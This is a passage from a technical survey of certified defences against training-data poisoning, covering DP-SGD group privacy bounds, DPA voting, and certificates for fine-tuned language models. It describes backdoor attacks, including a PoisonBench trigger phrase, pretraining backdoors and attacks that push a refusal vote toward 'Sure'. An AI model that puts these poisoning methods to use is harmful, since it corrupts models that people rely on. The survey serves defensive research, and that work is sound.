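Suppose training takes 800 steps with a sampling rate of 0.01 and a noise multiplier of 10. For one inserted example, the privacy profile contains roughly the (ε, δ) pairs (0.086, 0.00001) and (0.02, 0.004). Someone protecting personal records would report the first, because a δ of 0.004 is too weak a guarantee for patients in a large database. The larger δ does little harm in a vote with a wide lead. If 90% of the trained models vote for the winning label and 10% for its only rival, the simple group-privacy formula certifies 18 insertions with the first pair and 42 with the second.

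Even the best single pair bounds the effect of only one insertion, and the formula then applies that bound r times. It is better to calculate a separate profile for r insertions. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for several ways of drawing batches. The method relies on the fact that a batch rarely contains a large share of the r inserted points. With the CIFAR-10 settings above, only about one batch in 150,000 contains both of two particular inserted images.

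The usual conversion can also fail numerically, because a reasonable δ for a large group requires an extremely small δ for one example, which software may be unable to calculate. In *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, Ganesh (2024) ran a standard privacy calculator for 2,000 steps with a sampling rate of 0.01 and σ = 1, and it returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. In *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024) report that analysing the group directly reduced the noise needed for the same group guarantee by more than a factor of ten in several practical settings.

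### Rényi certificates and a mistake in the group bound

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, replaced the single pair with Rényi differential privacy. This measures how far apart two distributions of trained models are by averaging a power λ of the ratio between their probabilities:

D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^λ], with λ > 1.

The bounds for successive training steps simply add up. If the total is at most ρ, an outcome that had probability p before the attack has at most

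(e^ρ · p)^((λ−1)/λ)

afterwards. The defender can pick whichever λ gives the best certificate. In the 800-step example, a correct Rényi bound certifies 34 insertions. That is more than the 18 from the usual pair, but the conversion back to probabilities still loses something.

Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks on MNIST and 1,000 on Fashion-MNIST, each on the full dataset. For CIFAR-10 they trained 500 networks on subsets of 10,000 images. On Fashion-MNIST with σ = 3, they reported a certified accuracy of 52.21% at r = 80, while none of the earlier methods they tested exceeded 27.23%. Averaging the networks' confidence scores instead of counting their votes gave larger radii for very confident predictions but smaller ones for moderately confident predictions.

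However, the theorem behind these figures contains a mistake, which *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* corrects. To go from one changed example to r, Liu and colleagues replaced the sampling rate γ with 1 − (1 − γ)^r, the probability that a batch contains at least one of the r examples. They left the noise unchanged, as if r examples together could never shift the summed gradient further than one could. With 100 inserted images and the CIFAR-10 settings above, about 23% of batches contain at least one inserted image, and nearly 3% contain two or more, which together can shift the sum by two clipping lengths or more.

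The corrected Rényi bound keeps the new sampling rate and divides σ by r. It is valid, but it assumes that every batch with at least one inserted image contains all 100. It therefore allows for an average push of 22.6 clipping lengths per step, while the true average is at most 0.256.

The original mistake probably changes the Fashion-MNIST result only slightly. At r = 80, with batches of 128 from 60,000 images, the faulty theorem allows for an average push of 0.157 lengths per step, when it should allow for 0.171. The networks that Liu and colleagues certified at a radius of 80 should therefore still have a certified radius of about 73, if the noise behaves as it does in the worked case below. The mistake matters more as r grows, because batches are then more likely to contain several inserted examples.

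### The worst case for r insertions

Ganesh found the exact worst case for DP-SGD when an attacker can only add examples. His proof compares one training step with and without the insertions:

1. Fix which honest examples are in the batch. Each example enters independently, so the insertions don't change the probability of any particular selection, and the two cases can be compared one selection at a time.
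2. Subtract the gradients of those honest examples, which are the same in both cases. Without the attack, only noise remains. With it, there is noise plus the gradients of the inserted examples in the batch.
3. If j inserted examples are in the batch, their gradients add up to at most j clipping lengths. They reach this maximum when they all point the same way.

The whole step therefore reduces to a choice between two distributions on a line:

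P = N(0, σ²)

Q = Σ_(j=0..r) C(r, j) · γ^j · (1 − γ)^(r−j) · N(j, σ²).

N(j, σ²) is a bell curve centred on j, and its weight in Q is the probability that exactly j of the r inserted examples are in the batch. In a real network, the two cases are at most as easy to tell apart as P and Q.

This holds for every step, whatever model the earlier steps produced, so the defender can combine the steps as if they were independent draws. A program does this with the privacy loss, the logarithm of P/Q at the value drawn. It adds up the losses over all the steps, and if Z is the total, the profile for r insertions is

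δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z))].

Rounding always goes in the direction that makes δ larger, so the certificate stays valid.

Ganesh uses a one-parameter model, in which honest examples have a gradient of 0 and inserted ones always have a gradient of −1, to show that the bound is exact. But it is exact only for an observer who sees the model after every step. A prediction depends only on the final model, so the true effect of the insertions may be smaller. The inserted examples in a real attack, especially truthful ones, are also unlikely to have full-length gradients in the same direction throughout training.

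### From a profile to a certificate

Let p₁ be the probability that a trained model gives the winning label and p₂ the probability that it gives the runner-up. As with bagging, the defender uses cautious bounds on both, estimated from the votes of many models. Rearranging the definition of differential privacy shows that an outcome with probability p before the attack has a probability of at least e^(−ε) · (p − δ(ε)) afterwards. This is true for every ε, so the defender can use the ε that gives the highest minimum. The certificate in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* does so twice. The prediction holds if

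max_ε e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε)) + max_ε e^(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the least probability the winner can have after the attack. The second is the least probability that a model then gives a label other than the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner is still ahead. Both maxima include negative values of ε, which add the reverse inequality, from the poisoned data to the clean data.

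An attacker who can also delete examples might make r changes as r additions, r removals or any mixture. The defender checks each of these r + 1 combinations separately and keeps the weakest result. Merging them into one profile first would describe an attack with the worst features of several combinations, and possibly no real attack has all of them. Against an attacker who can only insert, the defender checks only one combination. This saves computation but hardly changes the budget at high noise levels, where adding an example has almost the same effect as removing one.

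### A worked case

Treating all the training noise as a single Gaussian draw works well when σ/γ is large (it was over 1,000 in the experiments of *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks*), because the random selection of examples then barely changes the shape of the noise. Under this approximation, r insertions over T steps move the centre of a single bell curve by

μ = r · γ · √T / σ

standard deviations. The certification condition then becomes

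r < σ/(γ√T) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))/2,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it.

In the example with γ = 0.01, T = 800 and σ = 10, each insertion adds 0.0283 to μ. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the second factor is 1.28. Since 1.28/0.0283 is 45.3, the prediction is safe against about 45 insertions.

The table shows the largest share of models that could vote for the rival after r insertions, according to this formula and according to group privacy with the usual pair.

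| Insertions r | Gaussian approximation | Group privacy, ε = 0.086, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 16% | 24% |
| 20 | 24% | 56% |
| 30 | 33% | no limit |
| 40 | 44% | no limit |
| 45 | 49.7% | no limit |

In the last column, each insertion multiplies the rival's possible share by about 1.09, so the bound grows exponentially. The separation μ in the middle column grows only in proportion to r, because each insertion moves the bell curve by the same distance.

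These figures hold only if each example is drawn independently. Training code more often uses batches of a fixed size, where an inserted example replaces a clean one. The sum then loses one gradient and gains another, so Ganesh's bound allows each inserted example to change the sum by up to twice the clipping length. In the worked case, this lowers the budget from 45 insertions to about 22.

For a fixed noise multiplier, the first factor in the condition equals σ times the square root of n/(average batch size × number of passes). Quadrupling the training data doubles the budget if the batch size and the number of passes stay the same. Under DPA with a fixed number of examples per shard, quadrupling the data would quadruple the number of shards and, if the vote shares stay the same, the budget.

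### DPA as a random choice of shard

DPA also has a privacy profile if the defender treats it as a random pick of one of its S shards. After r insertions, the pick lands on a changed shard with probability at most r/S, and that shard could reveal for certain that the data have changed. So

δ(ε) = r/S for every ε ≥ 0.

Accepting a larger ε doesn't lower δ at all, which makes ε = 0 the best choice. If v_c of the S models vote for the winner and v_s for the runner-up, the certification condition becomes

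(v_c/S − r/S) + (1 − v_s/S − r/S) > 1,

or v_c − v_s > 2r. This is DPA's own rule that an insertion can cut the lead by at most two votes. The only difference is in ties. For the 1,200 models that split 700 to 300, the condition certifies 199 insertions instead of 200, because it requires the winner to stay strictly ahead.

The theorem in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* uses δ = r/S for r replacements as well as r insertions. This value is too small for replacements when a hash assigns examples to shards. Removing the old example changes one shard, and the new example can land in another, so r replacements can change 2r shards. Suppose 100 models split 70 to 30. Ten replacements can change 20 of the winner's votes and produce a 50–50 tie, although the theorem would certify the prediction against 19 replacements. The correct δ for replacements is 2r/S, which matches the count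 by symmetric difference. For insertions, r/S is correct.

### DP-SGD and DPA on the same images

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* compares DP-SGD with DPA, which uses 100 shards on CIFAR-10 and 100, 150 or 200 on MNIST. Both methods start from a ResNet-18 image network pretrained on ImageNet, so the certificates assume that the attacker could not poison ImageNet. DP-SGD runs for eight passes over the training data with σ = 3 and an average batch size of 128. It trains on 50 randomly altered versions of each image to improve accuracy under this much noise.

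The new analysis certified more predictions than Rényi accounting for the same DP-SGD training. Whether DP-SGD or DPA does better on a given image depends on how strongly their models agree, as the formulas show for two classes with the CIFAR-10 settings:

| Vote split | DP-SGD, σ = 3, eight passes | DPA, 100 shards | DPA, 200 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 30% | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 90% to 10% | 26 | 40 | 80 |
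| 99% to 1% | 48 | 49 | 98 |

For the same vote split, DPA certifies more insertions than DP-SGD, so DP-SGD can do better only if its models agree more often. There is a fair chance they will, since each can learn from all 50,000 images, compared with 500 for each of 100 shards in DPA. But noise makes the private models less accurate, and adding more increases the number of certified insertions only if the vote stays nearly as one-sided.

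DP-SGD has no fixed ceiling on certified insertions like DPA's S/2, but in practice the number of trained models limits how many it can certify. With the allowance for sampling error that Jia and colleagues use, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models guarantees a winning share of only about 98.2%, which certifies 43 insertions on CIFAR-10. To certify 50, DPA's ceiling with 100 shards, the defender would need a unanimous vote of about 2,150 models.

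MNIST has slightly more images than CIFAR-10, and the same settings give it slightly larger budgets. For example, a vote of 90% to 10% certifies 29 insertions instead of 26. Training the CIFAR-10 models for 15 passes instead of eight would reduce the budget for the same vote to only 19 insertions, because each inserted image would be used in nearly twice as many steps. Extra passes are worthwhile only for images on which they make the models agree much more.

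### Attacks that also change the test input

Many attackers want the model to misclassify an input only when it contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. They insert training examples that make the model respond to the trigger, then add the trigger to the test image. A certificate against insertions guarantees that the poisoned and clean models agree on the image with the sticker, but not that they give it the same label as the image without the sticker.

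To cover both changes, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* also adds Gaussian noise to the test image. The prediction is the most probable label over the randomness in training and the noise in the image. If the attacker can change the test image by at most a distance Δ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and the noise has standard deviation s, the worst case for the image is a Gaussian shifted by Δ/s standard deviations. The defender adds the privacy loss from this shift to the losses from the training steps and uses the same certificate.

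With the Gaussian approximation, the two effects combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

total separation = √(μ² + (Δ/s)²).

In the 800-step example, the total has to stay below 1.28. If the trigger can be as large as one standard deviation of the image noise, μ has to stay below 0.80, and the budget falls from 45 insertions to 28. This assumes that 90% of the models still agree on the noisy image.

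DPA can also classify noisy copies of the test image. If δ_x(ε) is the profile of the image noise, the combined profile is

δ(ε) = r/S + (1 − r/S) · δ_x(ε).

With 100 shards, a vote of 90% to 10% and the same trigger, DPA's certified budget falls from about 40 insertions to 13. The loss is larger than for DP-SGD because each poisoned shard removes votes directly, and the trigger can also change votes on the other shards. But noisy copies add little computation for DPA, since the defender can reuse the same 100 trained models for all of them.

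The distance limit is small compared with the changes made by visible triggers. One of the MNIST experiments allows test images to change by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, 16 pixels could each change by 0.05 within that limit, but turning a three-by-three black square white is a change of 3. Certifying against a change that large would take image noise with a standard deviation well above 1, which would obscure the digit.

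## Certificates for fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to a task by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Developers often take these examples from contractors or public collections, so an attacker may be able to add some. A defender can apply DPA by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on each shard and taking a vote among their outputs. But DPA certifies one label at a time, whereas a language model generates an answer of many tokens (words or parts of words).

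### Why one certified label is not enough

Treating every possible answer as a class doesn't work for long answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens. The copies rarely write exactly the same one, so no answer gets much of a lead in the vote.

The copies can instead vote on one token at a time, but then each vote depends on the earlier ones. Suppose 20 copies have written "Heat the solution to" and vote 18 to 2 for "60" over "90". DPA gives this token a radius of 8. But if "Heat" had beaten "Cool" by only 11 to 9, two insertions could change the first word. The copies would then be continuing a different sentence, so the 18 to 2 vote would no longer apply.

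Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, define two guarantees for generated text. Let F(D, x) be the answer that the voting copies give to the prompt x after fine-tuning on the dataset D. For every dataset D′ with |D ⊖ D′| ≤ r,

stability: the first L tokens of F(D′, x) are the same as those of F(D, x);

validity: F(D′, x) does not produce a particular harmful output t, which the defender names in advance.

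Stability suits a laboratory instruction, where changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 grams could matter. Validity is enough for cleaning advice, where the answer can begin with "You should" or "To clean" but must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Because validity is a weaker requirement than stability, a prediction can often withstand more insertions under it.

### Counting the votes a harmful token needs

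Ghitu and Wicker's Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) certifies validity. It trains and votes exactly as DPA does, but its certificate counts how many votes an attacker would have to change before one particular token wins.

Suppose 20 copies vote on the first token of a reply to a dangerous request. The attacker wants "Sure", the start of an answer that complies. Ties go to the token that comes first in the alphabet. The cheapest attack always takes a vote from whichever token is currently leading and gives it to the target:

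| Votes moved | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Unfortunately" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3 | "I" |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | "I" |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | "I" |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | "I" |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | "Sure" |

Each insertion can move at most one vote, so no five insertions can produce "Sure". Two insertions could replace "I" with "Sorry", so the stability radius is only 1, but that change would be harmless.

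In general, let v_t be the target's starting votes and v_c those of any other token c. If the target loses ties, the attacker needs the smallest number m for which

sum over c ≠ t of max(0, v_c − (v_t + m − 1)) ≤ m.

The left side is the number of votes that the attacker must take from tokens that would otherwise equal or beat the target. In the example, it is 6 for m = 5, which is too many, and 4 for m = 6, which is achievable. The validity radius is therefore 6 − 1 = 5.

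When the target already has votes, the formula that Ghitu and Wicker print returns the target's final number of votes instead of the number moved. Suppose 500 copies split 300 to 200 and the runner-up is the target. Moving 51 votes is enough to make it win, but the printed formula returns 250. The proof describes the right attack, so the error is only in the counting.

### Longer outputs

To certify several tokens in a row, the defender can compute a radius at each position and use the smallest as the stability radius for the whole sequence. With fewer insertions than that, the first token cannot change, so every copy starts the second vote from the same text as before. The second token therefore cannot change either, and the same reasoning applies to each later token in the sequence.

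To certify validity, the defender feeds the copies the harmful phrase one token at a time and checks how many insertions would make them continue it at each step. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest radius, which is safe but lower than necessary. An attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win every vote, so the token that requires the most insertions already gives a valid lower bound. Either way, the certificate covers only that wording at that point in the answer, so a certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" does not cover "combine ammonia and bleach".

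Voting on every token is slow because all the copies must wait for each result before they can continue. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also consider voting on phrases. Each copy writes several tokens on its own, and the defender counts identical phrases as votes for the same class. The certificates work as before, but long phrases split the votes, since copies may write phrases that have the same meaning but differ by a word.

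In tests with phrases of five tokens, the validity guarantees were similar to those for single tokens and took about a fifth of the computation. Later phrases were often more robust than earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that the copies tended to fall back on stock sentences, such as an apology and a refusal, especially when each shard had little data. Part of the measured robustness therefore comes from copies that give the same standard reply to many prompts.

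The multi-turn version assumes the attacker needs a harmful answer to survive a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?". Like the collective certificates for images, it solves one optimisation problem over all the prompts and does not show which ones stay safe.

### Tool calls with 500 shards

The largest experiment concerns agents, which are language models that act by calling outside software such as a calendar or a payment service. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters, on each shard. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They counted all the other valid tool calls as harmful outputs.

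| Method | Chose the right tool | Median radius | Time per answer, one graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 40% | – | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 copies, last three layers tuned | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |
| 500 copies, all layers tuned | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |

Ghitu and Wicker's radius is the smallest number of changes that might succeed, so a radius of 249 certifies 248 insertions. The smallest attack that might succeed is about 0.5% of the training set, which is also the maximum for shards of 100 examples. The figure assumes that a hash assigns examples to shards, as in DPA, and for replacements the certified number is 124.

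A true median of 249 requires that, on half of the test prompts, at least 496 of the 500 copies chose the same call, although no two copies shared a training example. That is possible because all the copies started from the same model and training changed each one only a little. But if the experiment counted votes as the printed formula does, closely divided votes could have scored almost as high, so the median needs checking against the code.

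The median radius also counts wrong answers. If 67% of the answers are correct and half of all answers have a radius of at least 249, as few as 17% could be correct and have a radius that large.

The gain from 40% to 67% shows that the copies learned something useful from 100 examples each. Ghitu and Wicker do not report the accuracy of one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown.

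Training the 500 copies took under two hours on one graphics card, but each answer took 500 times as long as with a single model. Running the copies in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but require much more hardware. Tuning only the last three layers is faster because the copies share the other 13, but it reduced accuracy and the median radius.

### Preference tuning with 20 shards

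Ghitu and Wicker's other main experiment uses preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on such pairs. They tuned 20 copies of each of three models with one to four billion parameters.

The table shows how often the first token is certified not to change, and how many tokens from the start of an answer are certified on average. "Run-off" means that the copies vote a second time, between the two leading tokens.

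| Model | Measure | r = 1, DPA | r = 1, run-off | r = 9, DPA | r = 9, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | First token stable | 94.6% | 100% | 45.5% | 62.0% |
| OLMo-1B | Stable tokens | 6.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | First token stable | 86.3% | 100% | 9.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma2-2B | Stable tokens | 5.8 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | First token stable | 91.8% | 100% | 22.5% | 53.9% |
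| Qwen1.5-4B | Stable tokens | 6.3 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The run-off made a much larger difference here than for images, perhaps because there are thousands of possible tokens, so more first-round votes go to tokens that have no chance of winning.

Even so, a single insertion could change an answer after about eight tokens, or roughly half a sentence. Nine insertions could usually change it after the first word or sooner. One close vote ends the guarantee, and ordinary prose has many places where two words would work equally well.

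The copies also generated their tokens with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.25 (at 0, a model always outputs its most likely token), so DPA's certificate applies only if the defender fixes the random draws.

The guarantees for validity were longer. For each prompt, the harmful output was the reply that the dataset marks as helpful, which may be unsafe. One insertion could not change any first token to the harmful one, and the certificates covered an average of 20 to 25 tokens of the harmful reply. Against nine insertions, 26% to 55% of first tokens were certified, depending on the model, and the average certified length fell to eight or nine tokens.

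The multi-turn method raised first-token validity at r = 9 to between 93% and 99%, but it barely changed stability at the same budget, where OLMo-1B reached 46.3% instead of 45.5%. The paper's optimisation problem has two conditions the wrong way round. It maximises the share of prompts that an attacker can change, then uses that figure as the share that stays safe. It also restricts the attacker to copies that already vote for the harmful token, which are the copies an attacker cannot use according to the proof. This second mistake would make the guarantees far too high if it were also in the code, so the multi-turn validity figures are much less certain than the others.

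Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which the tool-calling experiment used, is much more robust than preference tuning. But the two experiments also differ in task, number of shards and output length, any of which could explain the gap.

### A measured attack

Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned about 10% of the preference data with an attack from PoisonBench, a collection of poisoning tests for language models. The poisoned examples trained the model to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". They measured the attack's success by how much more often the subject appeared than in the output of a model trained on clean data.

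Voting reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons. The highest success against a single model was 48.9%, for OLMo-1B and Tesla, and 20 voting copies cut it to 5.7%. For Qwen1.5-4B and immigration, success fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. Gemma2-2B was harder to poison even without voting, with success of at most 13.3% against the single model and 1.6% against the voting copies.

The certificates do not explain this result. With 20 shards, they cover at most about ten insertions, and poisoning a tenth of the data puts poisoned examples into every shard unless the attacker concentrates them in a few shards.

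Shorter training may account for part of the drop. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each copy for only 250, so that the total number of steps was equal. Each copy therefore had less opportunity to learn the attacker's association, and probably also the intended preferences. Testing a single model after 250 steps would separate the effect of voting from that of shorter training.

### The shared pretrained model

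All the copies in these experiments start from one pretrained model, and the certificates assume that no attacker has tampered with it. A text inserted during pretraining can affect every copy, so it could change all 500 votes at once. *Winter Soldier* shows that such an attack can work even if the behaviour it teaches never appears in the training data, so the attack is hard to find by searching the data for that behaviour.

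The same condition applied to the shared image features in earlier experiments, but here it covers far more data. It also covers any fine-tuning done before the split. For example, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned, so the tool-calling certificates hold only if the instruction-tuning examples were clean too.

Sharing a model also makes the method practical. A pretrained language model can learn to pick a tool from 100 examples, which are too few to teach an untrained model to write. Starting from the same model also keeps the copies in agreement, which increases the radius even if they have learned little from the new data. A large radius is therefore impressive only alongside a clear improvement over the original model.

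### Other routes to a guarantee

Certifying a single model would avoid running hundreds of copies. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does this by calculating, at every training step, a range that contains each parameter's value under any allowed attack. The calculation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. But the ranges widen from step to step and are especially loose for cross-entropy with many classes, the loss language models normally use. The privacy-based certificates in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* also apply to a training method rather than a particular kind of model, but the experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

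*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) limits how far an attacker can bias the DPO gradient by reversing up to a fixed number of preferences. One version of the method removes the preference pairs with the greatest influence, and another gives them less weight. The bound applies to the gradient, so it does not certify any of the model's answers, and it does not cover inserted pairs.

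*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a guarantee for whole answers without voting on tokens. The method draws an answer from one of several models, chosen at random, and compares the probabilities that all the models assign to it. It usually accepts the answer if most of the models could have produced it, and usually rejects it if only a few give it a high probability. After a fixed number of rejections, it returns no answer.

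If at least s of the models are safe, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most the number of tries times the average risk of the s safest models. The defender doesn't need to know which models are safe or to list the unsafe answers. With 20 models, s = 11 and ten tries, an attacker could completely control nine of the models. If each of the other 11 gives an unsafe answer once in a million times, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most one in 100,000.

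This method from Kalai and colleagues can be combined with sharding, although they did not design it for that. If each model is fine-tuned on its own shard, nine insertions can corrupt at most nine models, so the bound becomes a certificate for r = 9. However, the method may often return no answer, because even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always returns an answer after a limited number of rejections.

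In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) address the threat of a data supplier who controls more examples than a small insertion budget covers. A supplier who provides 5% of a 50,000-example dataset controls 2,500 examples, ten times the median radius in the tool-calling experiment. They therefore fine-tune one model per supplier, combine the models' predictions into new training answers, and train a single model on those answers. Under one of their rules for combining predictions, a token's probability differs from the original model's only if all the suppliers' models have moved it in the same direction.

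In one test, all four models learned to classify users' requests, but up to three were also trained on bad medical advice. The final model classified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the original model, and gave bad medical advice in at most 5% of its answers. Only the final model has to run when answering. But Narang and colleagues offer no certificate, and they did not test suppliers who know the rule and adapt to it. One attacker posing as several suppliers could also create false agreement.

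A final model of this kind could inherit a certificate from a vote, but only if the attacker has no influence over the prompts and every token of every new training answer is certified. The final model would then train on exactly the same data with or without the attack. Current certificates cover stable stretches of about eight tokens, so they could support this for tool names or other short outputs, but not for ordinary replies.

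## How many inserted points any learner can tolerate

Each budget so far is specific to one defence, and a better method might certify many more insertions. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit that would apply to every method. They conjecture that if a task takes at least m clean examples to learn, a learner trained on n examples can tolerate at most on the order of n/m poisoned ones.

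Suppose a learner needs at least m examples to learn a task. If its training set of n examples contains n/m poisoned ones, a random sample of m examples contains one poisoned example on average. Intuitively, the learner can't avoid it by taking a smaller sample, because that sample would be too small to learn from.

The formal version is about a single test input x, since some inputs are harder to learn than others. Here m is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gets x right with a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that every learner has an attack that makes it no better than a random guess on x, with an average size of at most a constant times n/m. The attacker may insert and remove examples, and the attack's size is the number inserted plus the number removed. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their data, such as a rule that always answers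 "faulty", because no attack can change their answers.

### A case with a proof

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a task in which each class has exactly one kind of input. Suppose a factory makes 100 kinds of part, each with its own stock code, and a learner has to match the codes to the kinds. The learner has no initial preference among the codes, so swapping two codes throughout the training data also swaps them in its predictions.

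The learner needs at least one gear in its training data to learn the code for gears. If 1% of records are gears, a random sample of m records contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^m, which reaches 90% at about m = 229. With n = 50,000 records, n/m is then about 218.

There are about 500 records of each kind, so an attacker has to relabel about 1,000 to swap the codes for gears and bolts. The learner then gives gears the right code only as often as it would have given them the bolt code before, which is almost never. With k kinds of part, the number of records the learner needs, m, is on the order of k, and the attack relabels about 2n/k of the n records, so the size of the attack shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to m.

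An attacker who can only insert records does nearly as well by adding 500 gears with the bolt code and 500 bolts with the gear code. The two codes are then interchangeable in the data, and no learner can give gears the right code more than half the time. So no defence can guarantee the right code for gears against 1,000 insertions. DPA with 218 shards of 229 records would certify about 97 insertions, because roughly 90% of its models were trained on at least one gear and the other models' votes are spread across different codes.

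### What the conjecture implies for DPA

If each shard has m examples, DPA has n/m shards and a radius of about (n/m) · g/2, where g is the lead as a share of the votes. With a lead of 80%, the radius is about 0.4 · n/m. If the conjecture is true and the base learner is the most data-efficient one, no other defence can beat DPA by more than a constant factor. The same holds for Finite Aggregation. The constant may still matter in practice, as it allows a factor of about ten in the stock-code example.

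The conjecture also suggests improving DPA by using base learners that need less data. If a base learner reaches the same accuracy with half the data, DPA can use twice as many shards, which roughly doubles the radius. Wang and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, a set of ready-made rules for distorting training images. On CIFAR-10, the new base models matched the old ones with about half the data, and DPA tolerated roughly twice as many changes at similar certified accuracy. On traffic signs, the new models needed a quarter to a third of the data, and DPA tolerated more than three times as many changes.

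Some of the gain may not come from the distortions, since the new models also trained for three to five times as many passes and with smaller batches. The certificate also has a problem, because one of the two sets of rules for CIFAR-10 was tuned on CIFAR-10, so in principle an inserted image could have influenced every shard through those rules. The other set came from ImageNet and gave a similar gain without this problem.

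One apparent exception, a defence based on nearest neighbours, tolerated far more poisoning than DPA where low clean accuracy was acceptable. Its advantage came from the learner. When Wang and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour rule with the same hand-designed image features as DPA's base learner, DPA became about as robust as the other defence.

### Where the conjecture holds and where it fails

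Wang and colleagues also give a more general argument. Suppose two possible data sources call for different labels on x, and turning one source into the other requires changing a share Δ of its examples. An attacker can then disguise one source as the other by altering Δ · n examples on average, while a learner needs at least on the order of 1/Δ clean examples to tell them apart. This supports the conjecture only if 1/Δ examples are also enough, and often they are not. Their proof for Gaussian classes has the same gap, because it gives a lower bound on m but no upper bound.

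Noisy labels provide an example of the gap. Suppose inspectors label one kind of part "faulty" 51% of the time and "sound" 49% of the time, and the learner has to find the more common label. This takes about m = 4,100 clean records for 90% confidence, so with a million records, n/m is about 244. But if the learner counts all million labels, "faulty" leads by about 20,000, and an attacker needs about 20,000 insertions to overturn the result. DPA with 244 shards would certify only about 97. With a 50.1% to 49.9% split, the ratio of insertions needed to n/m is ten times larger. So the conjecture fails for noisy labels if its constant must be the same for every task, and DPA can be far from optimal on such tasks.

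*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for tasks where some rule in a known class is always correct. It measures the richness of the class by its VC dimension V, the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, V is 2. If an attacker who knows the test input can replace r of the n training examples, the best error rate that a learner can guarantee is on the order of V · r/n. Without an attack, reaching an error rate of a takes on the order of V/a examples. If m = V/a, the learner can tolerate about n/m replacements at that error rate, as in the conjecture.

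This theorem concerns errors averaged over test inputs under the worst data distribution for each class, so it does not settle the conjecture for a single input. For noisy labels, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that the best excess error a randomized learner can achieve is on the order of √(V · r/n), up to logarithmic factors. The number of inserted points that learners can tolerate in the worst case then scales with n/m again, although they can tolerate many more on particular tasks, such as the inspectors' labels.

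The conjecture is also hard to apply to real data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that m is usually unknown, and that the conjecture can be too pessimistic about attackers who only insert examples and want to raise the overall error. In their tests on support vector machines, the best known attacks with 3% poisoned data raised the error by less than 4 percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits and by more than 30 points on a set of emails.

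### If every inserted example is true

The attacks on the stock codes needed false records. A true record of a gear shows the right code, so a learner that memorises the pairs can withstand any number of truthful insertions. A truthful attacker can therefore be much weaker than the lethal dose suggests.

Blum and colleagues measure this threat by the attackable rate, the share of test inputs that the learner would misclassify after an attacker adds some set of correctly labeled training examples. The attacker knows the training set and the test input and may add any number of examples, including none, so the attackable rate is at least the error rate, and it can be far higher. Suppose the true label of every number is negative, and a learner labels the widest gap between training points as positive. Its attackable rate is 100%, because the attacker can make any gap the widest by adding enough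 negative examples elsewhere.

For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, no learner can drive the attackable rate towards zero in two or more dimensions, however large the training set. The proof is easiest to picture on a globe:

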